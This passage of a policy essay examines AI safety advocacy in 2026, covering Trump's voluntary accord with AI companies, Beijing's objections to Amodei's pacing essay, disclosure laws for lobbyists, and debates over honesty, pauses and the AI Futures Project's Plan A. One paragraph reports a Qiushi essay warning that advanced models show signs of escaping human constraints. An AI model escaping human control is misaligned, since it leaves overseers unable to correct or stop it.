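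The federal government partly changed course soon after those attacks. On September 29 Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the accord recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators.

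Trump's language softened too. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to work on AI, and in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on November 19 he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The administration had accepted some of the safety measures but rejected the people who proposed them and most of the mandatory requirements. Concessions can evidently occur during a hostile campaign, though they might have been larger without it.

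Before September 2026, the public was not much divided by party on AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. The same year, Gallup found that 79 percent of Republicans and 88 percent of Democrats wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed AI development.

Worry about AI seems to have increased since the attacks began. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The summer's security incidents and the companies' own warnings could easily explain the increase. The gap between the parties could also be growing even as worry rises nationally, and Merkley and Stecula's climate research suggests that signals from politicians may take years to divide voters. AI could divide voters too, because a Republican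 president has called the danger a hoax and his allies associate concern about it with liberals. But politicians from both parties have backed AI safety bills, so voters are still getting mixed signals.

### Beijing's objections

Unlike the July letter, Amodei's September essay named a foreign target. He wanted China's help in slowing AI down, writing that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted the US government to keep China behind by refusing to sell it powerful chips or the machines for making them, and by cracking down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. Anthropic's paper on two scenarios for 2028 likewise argues that democracies must lead and should not make it easier for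 the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

*Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, replied the next day that the essay appeared to be about global safety but was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". Asked about the essay on Monday, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said countries should work together on AI and warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports both responses.

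The editorial, a response to Amodei's essay, is a direct example of Chinese state media calling safety a cover for containment. But the suspicion predated the essay. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, a year after the chip controls took effect, China objected to countries "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". A few days before Amodei's essay, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of copying American models, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. The essay was useful to the newspaper because the same author was asking for both cooperation and restrictions.

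Chinese scientists have been more receptive to slowdown proposals that do not single out their country. In October 2025 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, signed a statement organised by an American nonprofit that called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it. Their signatures suggest that Chinese experts do not see every Western warning about AI as a trick, though they do not indicate how the Chinese government would respond to a similar proposal.

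The Chinese Communist Party's own publications also treat the danger as real, not as an American invention. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The essay also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject from such an authoritative Chinese source.

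This was two months after *Global Times* dismissed Amodei's essay. The two positions are compatible, because someone can believe both that AI may escape human control and that the United States is using the danger to protect its lead. In September, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

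During Xi Jinping's state visit the same month, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei's essay had evidently not made this step impossible, but the evidence is limited, because a hotline leaves China's access to chips unchanged and does not require either country to slow down. In his November essay Amodei welcomed the hotline and repeated that the United States should seek China's cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

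## How much of their strategy should AI safety advocates disclose?

Amodei could hardly have softened Beijing's reaction by leaving chips out of his September essay, because he had publicly argued for export controls for years. Many other AI safety advocates have more choice about what to disclose, because they hold views that few people outside their field have heard. They disagree about how many of those views to publish.

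### Four things to disclose and three ways to hold back

Suppose a small group wants Congress to require a licence for training the largest AI models. Its aim is to stop people from losing control of AI, and it would be glad if licensing also slowed the industry down. It expects American licences to give the US government something to offer China in treaty talks. Its tactics include approaching two senators who worry about biological weapons and talking mainly about those. Its funder is a foundation started by a technology billionaire. The group could disclose its aim, the mechanism it expects, its tactics or its funder without disclosing the other three.

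The group can also hold back in different ways. It is silent if it never mentions the treaty or declines to discuss it. It uses selective emphasis if it talks about bioweapons because they sound more plausible, although it worries more about AI taking over. It is deceptive if it tells a senator's aide that it doesn't want to slow the industry down when it does.

Selective emphasis seems to be common among AI safety advocates. Leahy and Alfour (2023) attacked it in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. One commenter, who had talked to AI policy workers while evaluating a grant, replied that many of them seemed to warn officials about bioweapons while privately fearing an AI takeover more. The commenter did not call this lying, because the workers believed in both dangers, but thought that playing down the risk of a takeover when asked directly would be a lie.

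Another commenter on Leahy and Alfour described a Senate hearing at which Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, who ran the think tank RAND, how much risk human-level AI posed. Matheny answered "I don't know", then recommended audits and oversight of the chip supply. The commenter thought this response hid his real beliefs, but someone else replied that calling it a lie was a stretch. Listeners cannot easily tell honest uncertainty from evasion, so a group that wants people to trust its answers has to be open before anyone asks.

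### What advocates must disclose by law

Professional lobbyists in the United States must register with Congress once their work exceeds certain thresholds of time and money. Every quarter they report which bills they worked on, which chambers and agencies they contacted, and how much they earned or spent. They do not have to name the officials they met, and they can leave out most efforts to get the public to write to Congress.

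Under tax law, charities must publish an annual return describing their mission and spending, but they may black out their donors' names. Private foundations must list both their donors and their grants. Charities may lobby only to a limited extent and may not campaign for candidates, so groups that want to go further often organise under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. These groups can lobby freely and usually keep their donors secret. Political committees must name their donors, but a donor can be a 501(c)(4) group whose own donors are secret.

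The Foreign Agents Registration Act applies to people who do political work in the United States at the request or direction of a foreign government, company or other organization. They must register with the Justice Department, report their payments and label their publicity, although many lobbyists for foreign companies are exempt if they register with Congress instead. An American group does not have to register merely because it agrees with a foreign government.

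Organisations generally have to join the EU's Transparency Register before they can meet commissioners or senior officials. Registrants list the laws they want to influence, and non-commercial groups also name any donor whose contribution exceeds both €10,000 and a tenth of their budget. Since October 2025, political advertisements in the EU have had to name their sponsors. In 2023 the Commission proposed a directive that would also require people who lobby for non-EU governments to register.

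Courts have also let some advocacy groups keep the names of their members or donors private. In 1958 the US Supreme Court let the NAACP, a civil rights group, withhold its membership list from Alabama because members who had been publicly identified had lost jobs and faced violence. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a Hungarian law that required foreign-funded civic groups to register as such and publish their donors' names.

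These laws cover money and meetings, so advocates can nearly always choose whether to explain publicly how they expect a domestic rule to lead to a treaty.

### Power and legitimacy

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argues in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that people resist the AI safety community mainly because it gathers power. It raises a lot of money, places people in governments and companies, recruits students and tries to keep some research secret. Every effective group does some of this, but Ngo thinks AI safety does more because its members feel unusual urgency and focus on elites.

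His main remedy is legitimacy, which advocates can earn by informing the public and by designing ways to stop anyone from gaining too much power through AI. He also wants them to stop thinking it is their job to "ensure" a good outcome. People who think like that try to control others, meet resistance, and then decide they need more control.

If Ngo is right, explaining their motives helps advocates only a little. Karpf was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern about AI was genuine, and still wanted him to have less power. Disclosing funders and tactics probably does more for trust, because outsiders can check them more easily than motives.

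A reviewer commenting later under Ngo's essay argues that he underestimated American party politics. The reviewer expects any issue that gets enough attention to divide voters by party, because American society is already so thoroughly sorted that way. Advocates who wanted attention would then have to accept some polarization, however legitimate they were. The attacks of September 2026 fit this argument, since they came just as AI safety was getting more attention than ever. But the attackers mostly talked about wealthy funders and a network of insiders, as Ngo would have predicted, so advocates who depended less on either might have been easier to agree with and harder to attack.

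### Movements and money

Some advocates want to build a mass movement to gain legitimacy. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht argues that this would waste the public support they already have. When the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws, senators believed that the calls they received came from ordinary voters. If safety funders had organised those calls, supporters of the block could have dismissed them as astroturf, a paid campaign made to look grassroots. Leicht adds that Trump administration officials were already tracing advocates' funding and discounting advice from groups whose donors they disapproved of.

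Leicht also worries that a movement needs simple demands that rarely change, while useful AI policy changes with the technology, and that a movement's worst moments would damage expert groups that share its funders. Research on environmental protest suggests that loud activists can help moderates, but only if the public sees the two as separate. Leicht prefers narrow organisations such as Encode, which has worked on laws against child abuse material. But its narrow focus did not protect Encode from OpenAI's subpoena.

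Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes the best case against Leicht. Advocates spent years talking to executives and officials behind closed doors, and the secrecy made both left-wing Democrats and Silicon Valley investors distrustful. It also left the public debate to industry lobbyists, populists and a few violent people. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and the man the police arrested had posted in an anti-AI group's chat room. The article argues that an organised movement gives angry people an alternative to violence. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, also thinks advocates exaggerate the danger of involving the public, whom some treat like "a kind of wild and crazy god".

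The two sides disagree more about movements than about disclosure. Leicht calls the exposure of any hidden sponsorship inevitable. That is a reason not to build a movement secretly, but a group that named its backers on its first day would have no hidden sponsorship for a reporter to expose. It would look less spontaneous, and senators might discount it a little, but they would not feel tricked.

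Funders have their own reasons to keep their strategy private. If a foundation explains why it backs one group, doubts another and expects a third to persuade a particular committee, opponents can use that information against all three. The information also belongs partly to grantees, who may be in the middle of delicate negotiations. But opponents can usually find the grants anyway, and if the foundation doesn't explain them, opponents will supply their own explanations. Friendly groups that were refused money will also have to guess why. A foundation could address much of the concern about disclosure by publishing its grants and the general reasons for a programme while keeping individual meetings private.

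### Saying what one believes

Leahy and Alfour ran an AI company, Conjecture, and wanted all progress towards human-level AI to stop. They claimed that many AI safety researchers privately agreed but publicly endorsed the milder Responsible Scaling Policies, in which AI companies promise to add safeguards or pause as models become more dangerous. They argued that this made people who called for a stop look like a fringe, and that companies used the milder statements against them. Leahy and Alfour concluded that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive.

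Their definition, set out in the follow-up *On lies and liars*, counts omission and misdirection as lies whenever they predictably make people "more wrong", although it treats some lies as excusable. By this definition, a lobbyist who discusses one bill without mentioning a more ambitious one may be lying. Another commenter objected that nobody calls it a lie to support a partial cut in nuclear weapons without adding that world peace would be better.

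Some of the people accused also denied holding the hidden belief. Paul Christiano, whom the essay had singled out for his silence, replied that he often said the risk would be lower if AI came later and more slowly. One commenter, who admitted the estimates were rough and hasty, put the chance of catastrophe at 35 percent without new policy, 25 percent if the president ordered a pause in scaling up models, and 5 percent with a strong regulator. This person therefore had an honest reason to talk about regulation instead of a pause. Another commenter thought that climate scientists had helped their cause by saying the danger was real, but that pressing them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt it. That is a good argument for disclosing one's estimate of the danger without having to endorse a particular remedy.

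Leahy and Alfour's point about the effect on other people still holds despite these replies. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, one participant who had moved to Washington rejected their talk of lying and cowardice and had become more sympathetic to people working with government. But the participant agreed that concealing beliefs makes it harder for everyone else to be honest.

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), MIRI president Nate Soares argues that candour also works better, because "people can often tell when you're being fishy." He recalls advising the drafters of California's SB 1047 to write openly about extinction. One drafter thought the veto proved Soares wrong, because a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares thought politicians had taken the bill for an attempt by big companies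 to shut out competitors, since safety reports made little sense as a response to extinction.

Soares concedes that the veto is consistent with both explanations. His better evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. But most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment, and some members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public. The endorsements show that serious people will listen to an extreme claim. The politicians' caution suggests that they still expected agreeing with it to hurt them, and praising a book doesn't commit anyone to voting for a bill.

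### A simple calculation

A group deciding whether to publish its plan has to consider that the plan may come out anyway. Let B be the backlash if the group discloses the plan, and E the backlash if someone else exposes it. E will usually be larger because critics can also complain about the secrecy. Let G be the gain from openness, such as allies and trust, and q the chance of exposure if the group says nothing.

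Disclosure has a net cost of B − G. Silence has an expected cost of qE. Disclosure is therefore better when:

G + qE > B

Suppose that B is 10, E is 16 and G is 4, in whatever units the group uses to compare harms. Disclosure then has a net harm of 6. Silence has an expected harm of 3.2 if the chance of exposure, q, is 20 percent, and 9.6 if it is 60 percent. The two options are equal when q is 6 ÷ 16, or 37.5 percent, so the group should disclose if it thinks exposure is more likely than that. The table shows how the break-even point changes under other assumptions.

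| Assumption | B | E | G | Disclose if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 16 | 4 | 0.375 |
| Openness brings no gain | 10 | 16 | 0 | 0.625 |
| No extra anger about secrecy | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Exposure also costs allies 8 | 10 | 24 | 4 | 0.25 |
| The plan itself provokes little | 3 | 9 | 4 | Any value |

Small risks of exposure add up. A plan with a 9 percent chance of coming out each year has about a 38 percent chance of coming out within five years, just above the break-even point in the original example. Plans that many people have read, or that opponents could demand in a lawsuit, probably carry a higher risk.

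B should include only the opposition that the announcement adds. If an AI company would fight a licensing rule anyway because of its cost, its lobbying belongs in neither B nor E. Advocates who attribute all opposition to their own openness will overestimate B and keep quiet too often.

The right amount of disclosure can differ for each part of a strategy. Anyone can look up a private foundation's grants, so a group funded by one gains almost nothing by hiding that funding. The case for privacy is stronger for a list of senators to approach next month, which is unlikely to come out before the meetings. Few people would trust the group more for publishing the list, and keeping it private misleads nobody. The choice is less clear for the mechanism by which the strategy is meant to work. Publishing it lets experts find its mistakes and lets allies join in, but opponents can quote it for years,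 as ExxonMobil did with the La Jolla report.

The calculation omits the wrong of deceiving people, so lying to a senator would come out as the best option if q were low enough. A group should rule out deception first and use the calculation only to choose between disclosing its strategy and keeping quiet without misleading anyone. When it emphasizes only some of its reasons, it can ask whether the listener would feel cheated on learning the rest. A senator who supports a bioweapons rule and gets an effective one would have little reason to feel cheated, unless the group had said the rule would not slow the industry while hoping that it would.

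The original example also leaves out the effects on other groups. If exposure would set allies back 8 units, the break-even point falls to 0.25, but if disclosure would also set them back 5, it rises to about 0.46. Established policy groups in Washington worry about the harm from disclosure, which they call poisoning the well. A newcomer presents an idea badly, and congressional staff then dismiss it when someone more experienced raises it again. Leahy and Alfour worry that each group that hides its views makes outspoken groups look stranger. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a real campaign, so the formula is more useful for finding where two advocates disagree than for settling whether to disclose.

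### Public calls to stop

In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander criticised advocates for stating their demands more bluntly. He called their position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Its supporters want AI companies to stop even if rivals continue, worried employees to resign, and countries to restrict AI whether or not others do. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alexander also wants a global pause but doubts it will happen. If it does not, he wants the most safety-minded companies to be ahead and use their lead to make AI safe. Telling their staff to quit would weaken those companies.

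Mowshowitz agrees that a pause will probably not happen but thinks reasonable calls to stop would still help. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could announce a pause, move its researchers to safety and products, and resume if nobody followed. Irving admits that this conditional promise would be hard to keep, because managers would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether rivals were responding.

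The reply most relevant to disclosure came from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. His *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) argues that Alexander's fallback looks much the same to outsiders as an openly domineering plan, because in both, a few people decide that they are the good guys and race to build a dangerous technology before anyone else. Buterin wants people to act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. Alexander answered that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the safety-minded companies (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*).

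Both descriptions can be accurate, because Alexander ranks the plans by what he hopes for, while Buterin considers what would happen to everyone else if those hopes failed. If an advocate discloses only their first choice, they will seem generous until someone reads their fallback plan.

### The AI Futures Project's plan

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, disclosed its recommendations in July 2026 in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). The report sets out a scenario called Plan A, which it describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, American and Chinese government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project also wants all AI research to be public, dozens of companies to catch up with the leaders, and "mutually assured compute destruction", which is modelled on nuclear deterrence but aimed at computing power.

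Alexander helped write Plan A but is not listed as a co-author. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, he explained that he had written less of it than of the group's previous scenario, and that staying off the list would let him discuss it with "less PR blowback". Leaving a controversial name off a document is a common way to avoid backlash. Because Alexander disclosed his role himself, critics have little to expose.

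On December 1, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out what the group wants governments to do now:

1. **Pause.** Stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and "signal seriousness to China".
2. **Negotiate.** Try very hard to reach an international deal to slow AI down.
3. **Slow China if talks fail.** If there is no deal and the Chinese Communist Party seems determined to race regardless, resume development as slowly as possible "without losing to China", and look for ways to slow China down.

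Lifland also explained that the group thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so the United States cannot solve the problem by slowing down on its own. The group estimates that Amodei's proposal to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research would delay full automation of that research by only about two months. Amodei, by contrast, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

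Many American officials would probably stop reading at the pause. An interviewer asked Vice President Vance, who had read the group's previous scenario, whether the government could pause AI if it began to get out of control. He said he did not know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The third step answers that fear, so hiding it would make the plan harder to defend in Washington. Officials who had just called AI danger a hoax might still object that the United States would have given up months of progress before learning whether China was interested. Brief news reports could also omit the third step. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the July plan as "slow everything down".

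Chinese officials have less reason to object to an American pause, which would not hurt China, though they might suspect that work was continuing in secret. They might also welcome talks. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' September meeting. *Global Times* would quote the third step, which resembles what the newspaper called containment in Amodei's essay. The important difference is that Amodei wanted the restrictions to accompany cooperation, while Lifland would turn to them only after negotiation had failed. Chinese readers would want to know what happens to the existing chip controls in the meantime, because slowing China would not look like a last resort if those stayed in place.

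Lifland's reference to the Party rather than to China may also make a small difference. In Gruffydd-Jones's experiment, American criticism did not provoke Chinese citizens when it targeted their government. But the people who would negotiate this deal belong to the Party and may take the accusation more personally than the public would.

### Would a reciprocal wording be honest?

The group could describe its plan without singling out China:

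> Both countries should stop, under checks that each can carry out on the other. If either refuses, the other may resume work and try to slow down the one that refused.

The first sentence seems consistent with Plan A, which depends on a joint regime with China and on each side being able to hurt the other if the deal breaks down. The second goes further than anything Lifland wrote. Lifland wants the United States to avoid losing to China, and did not write that China would be entitled to slow American companies if Washington refused. If the group would accept that, the reciprocal wording is honest and fairer. If not, the wording hides a preference for an American lead, which readers could discover on the group's own blog.

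A more cautious version would keep the third step one-sided but add when it would end. The United States would try to slow China only after China had refused a deal that bound both countries, and would stop once China accepted one. American officials would know they had a fallback, and Chinese officials would have a way to avoid it. This version would be accurate only if the group would support lifting the restrictions.

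Either version might provoke less anger, but probably not much less. The shipping rules treated every country alike and still met fierce opposition, and Brazilians in one experiment reacted the same way to different wordings of foreign criticism. A right to slow the other side would also be worth more to Washington than to Beijing, because the United States and its allies control the most advanced chips, although China could withhold minerals. Chinese officials would notice this imbalance whatever the wording.

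An American pause would be better evidence of good faith, because it would cost American companies money before China had promised anything. Lifland puts the pause first for this reason, but it is the step American officials are least likely to take.
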